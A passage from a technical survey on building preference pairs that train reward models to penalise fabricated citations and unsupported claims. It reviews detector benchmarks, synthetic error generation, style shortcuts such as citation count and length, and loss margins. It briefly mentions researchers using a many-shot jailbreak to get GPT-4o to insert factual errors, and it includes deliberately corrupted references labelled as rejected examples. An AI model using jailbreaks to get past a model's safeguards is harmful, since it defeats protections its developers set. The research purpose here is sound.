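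| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title only | 1 | A fitting title, apparently credited to a real researcher who wrote on similar topics |

Ansari reports that all 100 citations combined several kinds of error, but this largely reflects the method, which gave each citation both a main and a secondary code. The most common secondary code, given to 63 citations, was for a plausible title that belongs to no real work, and almost any competently invented citation has such a title. The 29 citations whose secondary code was a misused identifier are more informative, because a reader who clicks such a link reaches a real paper. Ansari coded the sample alone, and it contains only what GPTZero's software could find, so it leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

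Some of the "wholly invented" citations in Ansari's set of 100 may be distorted copies of real ones. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same 100 through a checker that finds the closest real paper in Semantic Scholar and scores the similarity of each field from 0 to 100. The checker flagged 94 and passed 6 as genuine. The titles scored 62 on average, with many close to 100. The author lists matched much less often. Of the 47 citations that the checker rated "likely hallucinated" and for which it could extract authors, 45 had an author score below 30. A common pattern is therefore a title close to a real paper's, listed with the wrong authors. However, the index holds more than 200 million papers, so an invented title can also resemble a real one by chance.

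One of the 100 citations had already appeared in the reference list of an earlier preprint. Ansari suspects that a language model learned it there and reproduced it. A fabricated title can appear in several documents, which weakens any filter that accepts a reference because its text appears somewhere. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, guards against this by instructing its judge not to accept an unrelated paper's bibliography as the only evidence.

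### Whether synthetic fakes resemble real ones

Shi and colleagues made 2,500 fake references by altering real ones: 1,000 have a wrong title, 1,000 have wrong authors, and 500 have errors in other details such as the venue, year or identifier. They include a compound category when describing real errors and note that several fields are often wrong at once, but their breakdown of the synthetic set has no such category.

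They nevertheless conclude that the synthetic fakes closely reproduce real ones, because GPTZero's checker caught 1,809 of the 2,500 synthetic fakes and 338 of 467 real ones, or 72.4% of each. A chi-square test, which checks whether two proportions differ by more than chance would explain, showed no significant difference (p = 0.994).

Equal detection rates do not show that two sets contain the same errors. The overall rate $D$ is an average over kinds of error,

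$$D = \sum_k p_k d_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of fakes with error $k$ and $d_k$ is the detector's success on that error. Many different mixtures give the same $D$. Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented papers, 84% of wrong author lists and 60% of wrong years. It will catch 72% of a set with 40% invented papers and 60% wrong years. It will also catch 72% of a set that is half wrong author lists and half wrong years, with no invented papers at all.

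Results for the other detectors in *CiteAudit* also count against the claim:

| Detector | Synthetic fakes caught | Real fakes caught | Correct references flagged, synthetic set | Correct references flagged, real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 72.4% | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 75.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
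| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% | 26.2% |

Applying the chi-square test to GPT-5.2 instead of GPTZero gives a statistic of about 70, above the 3.84 threshold for a significant difference. Mixtral did much worse on fabricated references from real manuscripts, flagging a smaller share of them than of correct references. GPTZero's results also differed between the two sets, since it wrongly flagged nearly half of the correct references in the real set. One likely reason is that references in actual manuscripts are messier than database entries. If so, the chosen responses used to train a reward model also need to include untidy but correct references.

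The share of correct references flagged differs between the two sets by less than 0.04 percentage points for Gemini, Llama, Mixtral and a fourth model, Qwen3-Next, although sampling alone would typically produce a difference of about one point. The cause of this close agreement is unclear, but the agreement is a reason to put little weight on any close match in this comparison, including GPTZero's.

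### Citation count as a shortcut

Even with realistic fakes, a reward model may learn to count citations instead of judging them. Naboulsi's study, which shows how easily this could happen, uses 900 questions divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions concern well-known works, a third concern real but obscure works, and a third have no correct citation, so any work cited in response is a fabrication. Twelve open-weight models answered every question under four instructions, producing 43,200 answers and 40,840 citations.

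The twelve models come from three model families, each at four stages of training, from the base model, which only continues text, to the finished assistant. When Naboulsi asked for citations, the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in the models trained beyond the base stage. It fell from 9% to 0.8% in the base models, largely because they mostly stopped citing. In a later analysis with three more models, the rise was almost the same, but the fall shrank to two percentage points because one added base model fabricated more when asked for sources. The exact rates depend on a judge that used search and sometimes labeled real works as fabricated.

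In experiment E4, Naboulsi tested whether a reward model that never checks sources would favour the answers with more fabrications. Naboulsi trained a small preference model on four surface features of an answer: how many citations it has, how closely they follow a standard format, how plausible the authors look, and how plausible the venues look. The training answers came from one model family, Tülu 3, and the 3,600 test pairs came from another, OLMo 2. Each pair had one answer from the base model and one from the finished assistant. The preference model favoured the assistant's answer in 85.8% of pairs.

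Most of that preference seems to come from the number of citations. The base model gave 0.09 citations per answer on average and the assistant 1.31. As planned, Naboulsi controlled for this by keeping only pairs whose counts differed by at most one, and the preference fell to 78.8%. But in many of those pairs, one answer had a single citation and the other had none. Among the 904 pairs with equal counts, the preference was only 51.6%.

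Naboulsi acknowledges that the exact match was added post hoc, after the planned control proved too loose, and that 856 of the 904 pairs were ties. The 51.6% counts each tie as half a preference. In the other 48 pairs, the model favoured the assistant 38 times and the base model 10 times. Most ties probably come from pairs in which neither answer cites anything, so there are no formatting, authors or venues to compare. The result therefore supports the view that citation count drives the overall preference, but it provides little evidence about what happens when both answers have citations.

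A comparison between two later training stages, where citations are common, supports the same conclusion. The preference for the later stage fell from 64.7% to 50.4% once counts were equal. The experiment shows what a reward model could learn from surface features, but it does not show what existing reward models have learned.

Answers with many citations don't seem to be more reliable, which makes a preference for more citations more harmful. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that models gave as sources. They classed an address as hallucinated if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The archive is incomplete, so some of these addresses may once have worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode gave the most addresses,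 113 per question, and had the highest hallucination rate, 13.3%. In another test, GPT-5.1 gave about four times as many addresses per question as Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, and its addresses failed to load twice as often.

### Building the pairs

For training, the references in the rejected answers should vary in how they are wrong but not in how many there are. With the question "Which paper announced the discovery of the first pulsar?", each of these rejected references can face the correct one:

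| Corruption | Rejected reference |
|---|---|
| One field: year | Hewish, Bell, Pilkington, Scott and Collins, "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source", *Nature*, **1970** |
| One field: authors | Hewish, Bell, Pilkington, Scott and **Cole**, "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source", *Nature*, 1968 |
| Compound: near-copy of the title, invented authors, wrong journal | **Harding, Ellis, Moore, Webb and Lowe**, "Observation of a Rapidly **Pulsing** Radio Source", ***The Astrophysical Journal***, 1968 |
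| Compound: invented paper with real authors | Hewish, Bell, Pilkington, Scott and Collins, **"Periodic Radio Emission from a Compact Star in Vulpecula"**, ***Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society***, 1968 |
| Real but unsupporting | **Pilkington, Hewish, Bell and Cole, "Observations of some further Pulsed Radio Sources"**, *Nature*, 1968 |

Every row contains one reference, in the same format as the correct one, so the number of references and the presence of page numbers or a DOI don't reveal which row is correct. The single-field versions are hard negatives. The compound versions are closer to what Li and colleagues and Ansari found in real papers. Neither sample is a reliable guide to the right proportions, because both come from papers that people had edited and submitted, and the policy may make different errors. A developer can get a better estimate by asking the policy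 for references on many topics, looking them up and counting how often each field is wrong.

The correct references should include obscure papers so that, as with swapped names, fame doesn't indicate which side is right. Otherwise the reward model will learn to give low scores to correct citations of little-known research.

Unsupporting sources take more work to create. The replacement has to fit the subject, as the 1968 follow-up paper does by sharing three authors, the journal, the year and the topic with the correct one. But a related paper may also support the claim, which would make the label wrong. Many later articles and textbooks would support the statement that Bell Burnell discovered the first pulsar. Only one paper announced the discovery, so a claim about which paper did so is safer to use. For other claims, someone has to read the replacement, or a judge has to compare its text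 with the claim.

The checkers in *CiteAudit* and *Source or It Didn't Happen* cannot do this labelling, because they compare bibliographic details and would accept the follow-up paper as real. The number of such pairs to make is also hard to determine. Naboulsi's judge had a label for real works that do not support the claim but never used it, so the study gives no estimate of how common such citations are.

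Some chosen answers should have no citation. Naser also asked the ten models questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal one. A reward model that had seen only answers with references would have little basis for scoring such responses. For other questions, like the unanswerable third of Naboulsi's set, any citation would be wrong. If the question is "In which 1963 paper did Jocelyn Bell Burnell announce the first pulsar?", the chosen answer explains that there is no such paper, because she did not notice the signal until 1967, while the rejected answer supplies a title and a journal.

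In such a pair, the chosen answer has no citations and the rejected one has at least one, so the counts cannot be equal. If all the unequal pairs were of this kind, the reward model could learn that fewer citations are better. Balancing them with pairs in which the answer with more citations is correct prevents this. For the original pulsar question, the chosen answer would cite the 1968 paper and the rejected one would wrongly state that nobody published the discovery. In a set of 1,000 pairs, 800 might have equal counts, 100 might favour the answer without a citation and 100 the answer with one. A model that only counted citations would order half of the 200 unequal pairs correctly, no better than guessing, and would have no basis for ordering the other 800.

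## Adding unsupported claims to fluent text

Language models also add details that nobody asked for, like the sentence about Bell Burnell pinning the first chart recording above her desk. A developer can produce rejected answers with such errors by letting a language model write freely instead of changing one name or reference. The text can resemble a real hallucination more closely, but it is harder to tell which parts are false and to keep the style from revealing them.

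### Four ways to get the false text

| Procedure | Input | Instruction to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a claim | A question and a checked answer | Add one specific, plausible detail that the source does not contain, and change nothing else | The same answer with one extra claim in a known place |
| Write a flawed answer | A question, usually with a correct answer | Write a complete answer that reads well but contains subtle errors of a given kind | A new answer with errors in unknown places |
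| Withhold the source | A question about a particular document, without the document | Answer the question | A guess, which a checker compares with the document |
| Sample and check | An ordinary question | Answer the question, several times over | A mixture of answers, from which a checker picks the false ones |

In an early example of insertion, Mishra and colleagues trained a detector, FAVA, on errors they had inserted into text, including invented or unverifiable statements.

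HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark, used whole flawed answers. A language model wrote several for each question, and a selection step kept the best. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) adopted this design for dialogue. Its prompt gives the model a role, describes one error pattern with an example, and lists style rules. The model writes three candidates per pattern, and a judge scores each from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more hallucinated and more plausible answers. These two criteria can conflict, because a blatant falsehood is seldom plausible.

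Newer datasets still contain planted errors. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 correct outputs for each error type and had GPT-4o write five flawed versions of each, which left 90,088 examples after filtering. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite news articles with contradictions, fabrications or distortions of context, each at three levels of severity. Even the mild contradictions and fabrications were not very subtle, since a model judge gave them only about 1.2 to 2.0 out of 5 for credibility and factual accuracy.

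### Withholding the source

Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, instead collected errors that models made while trying to answer. They built their dataset, PsiloQA, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a random Wikipedia passage and writes three questions of varying difficulty, each with a reference answer.
2. Other language models, 24 in all, answer the questions without seeing the passage.
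3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and marks the words that are inconsistent with them.
4. Filters remove subjective questions, questions that make no sense without the passage, and refusals to answer.

This produced 63,792 training examples in 14 languages. Labelling by GPT-4o cost about $535, or less than one cent per answer. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labelling of the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a dataset of real model answers, cost about $3,000, or roughly 50 cents per answer.

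GPT-4o's labels were also fairly good. On 100 English answers, the text it marked overlapped by 71% with the text that three human annotators collectively marked. The annotators' overlap with one another averaged 77%.

PsiloQA would need two changes before it could be used to train a reward model. GPT-4o wrote all the reference answers, so if these became the chosen responses, the reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4o's writing. Having one model answer each question twice, with and without the passage, would avoid this. The second change would be to keep refusals, which the filter discards, because "I don't know" is often better than a wrong guess and would make a useful chosen response.

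### Cost, certainty and realism

| Procedure | Cost | Certainty of the label | Closeness to natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a claim | Low | The place is certain, but the claim may be true | Low, because the instruction decides where the error goes |
| Write a flawed answer | Low to moderate | Moderate, because the answer may contain extra errors or none | Low to moderate |
| Withhold the source | Moderate | High if the document settles the question | Fairly high, but with too many questions that the model cannot answer |
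| Sample and check | High | Depends on the checker and on how often the model errs | Highest, especially if the policy writes the answers |

Qiu and colleagues chose injected errors for their benchmark partly because natural errors are rare and costly to annotate. When errors are rare, the labels are also less reliable, as with fake references. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are false, it flags 45 of them along with about 48 true ones, so about half of the flagged answers are true. If withholding the source makes 800 of the 1,000 answers false, the same checker flags 720 false answers and only 10 true ones.

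It is less clear how much the realism of the errors matters. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared detectors on 6,461 human-annotated examples, mostly by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. FAVA, which was trained on inserted errors, scored only 0.235 on real model answers annotated by Mishra and colleagues, but 0.761 on RAGTruth's summaries, which are also real model outputs. No detector exceeded 0.327 on Mishra and colleagues' answers, so something besides FAVA's training on inserted errors evidently makes that test hard.

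A detector trained on PsiloQA scored 0.556 on Mu-SHROOM, a dataset whose answers came from the same language models as PsiloQA's. It scored 0.072 on RAGTruth's questions, where only about 4% of the words are hallucinated, because it flagged far too much text. Huang and Lane attribute the excess flagging to the detector's training data, where they found errors in 96% of examples. Rykov and colleagues' own count of about 14,000 error-free examples implies a figure nearer 80%, but most examples contain errors either way. Training on pairs avoids this imbalance because every rejected answer comes with a chosen one.

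None of these results isolates the effect of the procedure, because the datasets also differ in size, questions and labelling rules. A reasonable compromise is to use inserted claims, which are easy to produce, for coverage and to add as many checked errors from the policy's own output as the budget allows.

### False or merely unsupported

An instruction to add something that the source does not contain guarantees that the claim is unsupported, but not that it is false. Suppose the source is the 1968 *Nature* paper and a model adds one of these sentences about Bell Burnell to the correct pulsar answer. The label for the longer answer, compared with the original, depends on what the reward should penalise:

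| Added sentence | Truth | Penalise only falsity | Penalise only lack of support | Penalise both, falsity more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She received a Special Breakthrough Prize in 2018. | True | Not worse | Worse | Slightly worse |
| She kept the first chart recording pinned above her desk. | Unknown | No label, so drop the pair | Worse | Slightly worse |
| She received a Nobel Prize in 1974. | False | Worse | Worse | Much worse |

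All three sentences are unsupported, so a checker given only the *Nature* paper cannot distinguish between them. A developer needs evidence from beyond that paper to penalise false claims.

Lack of support is the better criterion when the task is to report what a document says. A summary of the *Nature* paper, for example, should not mention a prize from 2018. In an answer to an open question about pulsars, the same criterion would penalize a true and possibly useful detail.

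Penalising claims only because the source doesn't support them is particularly risky for a closed-book reward model, which is given the answer but not the source. If the source mentions the year 1967 but not a prize, the answer alone doesn't show this. The easiest way for the model to lower its loss is then to give lower scores to extra detail of any kind. It is safer to penalise false claims and drop pairs in which the added claim's truth is unknown.

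To penalise both faults, and falsity more heavily, the developer again needs more than one kind of pair. The developer can pair the original answer with the one about the chart recording, and pair the chart recording answer with the one about the Nobel Prize. Training on both pairs pushes the scores into the intended order.

Existing datasets classify hallucinations differently. According to Belikova and Rykov, ANAH labels contradicted and unverifiable sentences separately, while FActScore, a method that checks an answer claim by claim, combines them as "unsupported". FaithBench, a dataset of summaries, has a "benign" category for acceptable hallucinations. Separate labels are more useful for training a reward model because the developer can change what the reward penalises without relabelling the data.

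### When style gives the answer away

An inserted claim makes an answer longer and more specific. A model that has to sound convincing may also omit hedges such as "probably" and "around" that a careful answer would include. If people wrote the true answers, a reward model can rank the answers in each pair by recognising machine-written text.

Aristombayeva and colleagues measured this last effect. In their training data, people had written all the true articles and language models all the false ones. They then tested two detectors on Russian articles that broke this pattern, including false stories written by people and true articles that Gemini had rewritten under instructions not to introduce errors. The table gives the share of articles that each detector flagged as false:

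| Article | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by people | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| True, rewritten by Gemini | 100% | 58.6% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96.2% |
| False, written by Gemini | 98.6% | 89.3% |

ReMBERT flagged every faithful rewrite, so it could not separate true articles from false ones when the text was machine-written. mDeBERTa could still separate them to some extent. Gemini may have introduced a few errors while rewriting, but hardly enough to explain such large increases. The high scores on false stories written by people are also hard to interpret, because Aristombayeva and colleagues took those stories from a fact-checking site and the true articles from news outlets, so the two groups differ in register as well as accuracy.

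Xie and colleagues tried to remove such differences by having a language model summarise the style of the true answers and adding the summary to the prompt as rules. On one dialogue dataset, a combined measure of the distance between true and false answers was 0.256 with their method and 0.362 with HaluEval's. On another dataset, the distance fell only from 0.418 to 0.398.

The detectors reached an average F1 of 0.938, but this doesn't show that they had learned to check facts. Two of the three error patterns were nonsensical and irrelevant replies, which a detector can spot without checking any facts. In addition, three quarters of the examples were hallucinated, and on data with those proportions a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.857.

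### RM-Bench

Reward models often have style preferences before they are trained on any manufactured errors. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite an analysis of open preference datasets in which the longer answer was chosen 56% to 63% of the time. Reward models trained on such data tend to favor longer answers even more strongly.

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to measure how far style can override correctness. It has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote correct answers. The researchers then used a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt whose examples overcome a model's reluctance, to make it insert factual errors into them. Human annotators checked both versions. For code and mathematics, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and automatic tests identified a correct and an incorrect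 answer.

Every answer comes in three styles: concise (1), detailed (2), and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists (3). Each correct version faces each incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy when the correct answer has style $i$ and the incorrect one style $j$, then

$$\text{Easy}=\frac{a_{21}+a_{31}+a_{32}}{3},\quad \text{Normal}=\frac{a_{11}+a_{22}+a_{33}}{3},\quad \text{Hard}=\frac{a_{12}+a_{13}+a_{23}}{3}$$

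In the Hard comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave the highest score of the three, 4.66, to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

In 2024 the reward model with the best average got only 46.6% of Hard comparisons right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores have since risen a great deal, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models trained on up to 40 million preference pairs, shows:

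| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| The same, with 40 million pairs | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

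Not all later results are this high. *Skill-RM* (2026) describes a judge that follows written evaluation procedures, the best version of which averaged 91.5%. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model from Chen, Zhao and colleagues averaged 75.7%.

A high Hard score alone can be misleading. SOLAR scored higher on Hard than on Easy, which suggests that it favoured plainer answers. Wang and colleagues produced a stronger version of this effect by weighting training pairs based on length alone. Hard accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.3% and Normal accuracy from 70.0% to 66.7%. The reward model had mostly switched from preferring long answers to preferring short ones. The newer Skywork models improved on all three measures, so they must also have become better at judging content.

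Only the 129 chat prompts test planted factual errors. The average gives each of the four subjects equal weight, so a model with 96.0% overall must have scored at least about 84% on chat, even with perfect scores on the other three. Chen and colleagues' model scored 71.2% on chat, only slightly better than 2024's top model, which scored 69.5%.

Correct and incorrect chat answers also differ in length within the same style. In the detailed style, correct answers average 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) and incorrect ones 406. With Markdown, the averages are 423 and 489. A preference for shorter answers would therefore tend to help even in the Normal comparisons, and may partly explain SOLAR's chat score of 78.6%, the best among the top 20 models in 2024.

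### Matching the two answers

The most direct way to control for writing style is to rewrite both answers with the same model and instructions. Rewriting only the false answer would leave the difference that ReMBERT exploited. A checker then has to compare each rewrite with its original, because the rewriting model may correct the planted error or introduce a new one.

Rewriting doesn't equalise the amount of detail, so if the rejected answer has an extra false claim, the chosen one needs an extra true claim of similar length and precision. In the pulsar example, the chosen answer can mention the 2018 Breakthrough Prize and the rejected one the 1974 Nobel Prize, so that both name a prize and a year. Each prize should be right in some pairs and wrong in others, as with swapped names.

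Confidence needs the same treatment, which takes four versions of each answer pair:

| | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| True | She received a Special Breakthrough Prize in 2018. | I think she received a Special Breakthrough Prize, probably in 2018. |
| False | She received a Nobel Prize in 1974. | I think she received a Nobel Prize, probably in 1974. |

Pairing each true version with each false one gives four training pairs. A reward model that simply scored confident answers higher would get one pair right and one wrong, and would have no basis for ordering the other two. A model that scored cautious answers higher would do no better.

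A developer who also wants the reward model to favour caution about doubtful claims needs separate pairs in which both answers make the same false claim and the cautious one is chosen. The developer also needs pairs in which both answers make the same true claim and the confident one is chosen. Otherwise the reward model could learn to prefer hedging everywhere.

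## Training the reward model on the pairs

Suppose a reward model scores the correct pulsar answer at 1.2 and the version with the wrong year, 1965, at 0.4. The chosen response leads by 0.8, so the loss is

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-0.8}\right)\approx 0.37$$

The slope of this loss determines how strongly the pair changes the model's weights. Its size here is 0.31, compared with 0.5 when the two scores are equal, and it shrinks towards 0 as the lead grows.

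### Requiring a margin

A developer can require the chosen response to lead by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m)}\right)$$

With a margin of 1, a lead of 0.8 is 0.2 too small. The loss rises to about 0.80 and the slope to 0.55, although the scores are unchanged. The pair also keeps more influence as the lead grows. At a lead of 3, the slope is 0.12 instead of 0.05.

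Using the same margin for every pair achieves little, because the scores have no fixed scale and the model can widen every lead by multiplying all its scores by a constant. Margins are more informative when they vary with the size of the error. *When Distance Distracts* (2025), a study of the Bradley-Terry loss, describes a version from Meta's Llama 2 project that sets the margin to the difference between the two answers' ratings. Instead of using a margin, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on whether the two answers are at the same, neighbouring or distant quality levels.

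Multiplying a pair's loss makes the pair count for more but doesn't change the lead at which its influence fades. At a lead of 5, the loss has a slope of 0.02 with a multiplier of 3 and 0.12 with a margin of 3. For citations, a developer could use a margin of 1 for a wrong year and 3 for an invented paper.

Margins are less suitable for doubtful labels. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) argues that, for models that judge answers, a large margin helps when labels are clean but may be unrealistic when they are noisy. If an edit has left an answer true, a margin of 1 raises the loss at equal scores from 0.69 to 1.31, which pushes the reward model harder towards artifacts. Margins therefore suit edited dates better than edits about who deserves credit for a discovery.

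### Mixing in general preference data

A reward model trained only on factual pairs has little reason to prefer a helpful answer to a useless but true one. Developers therefore add ordinary preference pairs, in proportions that vary widely:

| Project | What it trains | Training pairs | Share of special pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | Reward model | 33,242 | 17.5% manufactured from FEVER claims |
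| F-DPO | Policy | 45,000 | 44% with a factual chosen response and a hallucinated rejected one |
| Crome | Reward model | About 210,000 | About 71% synthetic, covering five qualities as well as ties |

These shares are examples rather than recommendations, because neither reward-model project tested a range of them. To find the best share, a developer has to train with several and compare the results on both factual and general test pairs.

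Chaduvula and colleagues came closest to such a test with their method, F-DPO. They removed the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were hallucinated, which raised the share of factual pairs from 44% to 57%. The hallucination rate rose in three of the five models they tested and fell in two, but the average factuality score improved in four. Removing the pairs also made the dataset smaller, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a higher share of factual pairs.

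General-domain data can matter a great deal. FactAlign, another method that trains the policy directly, has a published gain of 24.8 points on a measure that combines the accuracy and number of an answer's claims. When its developers trained without general-domain data, they found a loss of 0.41 points. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, also retrained it without that data and found a loss of 2.64 points.

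Mixing human-labelled and synthetic pairs doesn't always help, though. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite answers to make them better or worse in specified respects, such as accuracy and coverage. On a question-answering dataset, a small reward model ordered 63.7% of test pairs correctly after training on human-labelled pairs, 61.3% after training on the synthetic pairs and 68.0% after training on both. But when a language model labelled the synthetic pairs after the answers had been written, mixing lowered accuracy to 61.3%. The test measured general preferences and did not separately measure accuracy on factual errors.

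Adding more factual pairs can stop helping. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reports that as a Llama 2 model was trained on more of them, its scores soon peaked on two factuality tests and fell sharply on a third. Chaduvula and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B had a hallucination rate of 5.0% when trained on a quarter of their data, and 1.2% when trained on either half or all of it.

The kind of error matters as well as the number of pairs. *SeaPO* (2025), a method that trains on injected errors, found that rejected answers with almost everything wrong brought negligible improvement. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, paired good answers from a weaker model with deliberately bad ones from a stronger model, because the pairs might otherwise have been too easy for the reward model. Natural errors also belong in the mixture, since Malik and colleagues found them harder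 for reward models than induced ones.

### Caution and short answers

Too large a share of factual pairs can teach a reward model to favour short answers. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with 5 claims is entirely true 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time, so in pairs made from natural errors the rejected answer will often be the longer one. The same pairs can also teach the model to favour vague or hedged answers, which make fewer checkable claims, and a closed-book reward model may learn to give lower scores to unfamiliar facts.

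General preference data usually has the opposite bias, toward longer answers. Suppose the longer answer wins in 60% of general pairs and 30% of factual ones. If a third of the pairs are factual, longer and shorter answers win equally often overall. If two thirds are factual, the shorter answer wins 60% of the time. Even with the balanced mixture, the reward model can learn to prefer short answers to factual questions and long answers to everything else.

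Matching lengths within each pair is safer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) built pairs from a model's own answers, requiring the two answers to differ greatly in factuality but by less than 10% in length. To prevent excess caution, the mixture also needs pairs in which a complete, correct answer beats a vague one or an unnecessary "I don't know".

### Crome and neutral pairs

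Matching works for features that a developer has thought of. Crome, a Google DeepMind method, is meant to deal with the others too. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, started from about 60,000 general preference pairs and added two kinds of synthetic pairs:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies five qualities that should determine which answer is better, such as accuracy and relevance.
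2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, while trying to leave everything else alone. The original and the rewrite form an ordinary pair.
3. Other pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, get a new question that neither answers. Since both are now useless, the pair counts as a tie. The paper calls these "irrelevant query neutrals".
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the developers keep those that it orders wrongly or is unsure about.

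For example, a neutral pair could attach the correct pulsar answer and a longer version to the question "How do I descale a kettle?" A reward model that likes length would score the longer one higher, and training would penalise it for that. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)+\ln\left(1+e^{\Delta}\right)\right]$$

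The loss for a tied pair is the average of two ordinary losses, one with each answer treated as the chosen one. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Srivastava and colleagues gave ties the same weight as ordinary pairs.

Crome was compared with RRM, an earlier method that also adds synthetic pairs, on RewardBench and reWordBench. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, and reWordBench repeats RewardBench's questions with changes, such as paraphrasing, that should not affect the choice. Two types of reward model were trained from Gemma-2-9B, one that scores each answer separately and one that reads both answers and picks the better.

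| Test | Separate scores: RRM | Separate scores: Crome | Direct comparison: RRM | Direct comparison: Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 83.5% | 85.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Safety | 73.1% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 94.4% | 95.7% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Hard chat questions | 69.2% | 65.8% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| reWordBench | 65.7% | 69.8% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

The Crome paper's headline gains, of up to 5.4 points on average, 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning, come from the direct-comparison model. The more usual kind of reward model gained only 2.0 points and did worse on hard chat questions. Neutral pairs evidently helped, since every version of Crome that included them did better than the version without them. But none of these tests measures factual errors separately, and the rewrites changed other qualities besides accuracy.

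Crome's use of irrelevant questions needs care in a factuality-aware reward model. If one answer about a pulsar is correct and the other names the wrong discoverer, labeling them a tie because they are paired with an unrelated question about a kettle teaches the model to ignore a falsehood. Building ties from two true answers avoids this. The two answers can share the original question if they state the same facts in different styles.

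The filter can also raise the share of wrong labels. In the earlier example, 20 of 875 pairs, or 2.3%, had a true edit marked as worse. If the filter keeps a fifth of the 855 correctly labeled pairs but 15 of the 20 mislabeled ones, the mislabeled share rises to 8%.

### F-DPO

Factual pairs can also train the policy without a separate reward model. F-DPO, which Chaduvula and colleagues presented in January 2026, does this by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO). They prepared the data as follows:

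1. Start with about 80,000 general preference pairs from a collection called Skywork.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini label each answer 0 (factual) or 1 (hallucinated).
3. Have a language model rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle errors.
4. Combine the real and synthetic pairs, and balance the mixture.
5. Swap the two answers wherever the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual.

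Of the resulting 45,000 pairs, 20,000 have a hallucination only in the rejected answer, 15,000 have two factual answers, and 10,000 have two hallucinated answers.

Ordinary DPO measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved towards the chosen answer since training began:

$$d = \ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

F-DPO subtracts a margin $\lambda$ when the two factuality labels, $h_c$ and $h_r$, differ:

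$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1+e^{-\beta\left(d-\lambda(h_r-h_c)\right)}\right)$$

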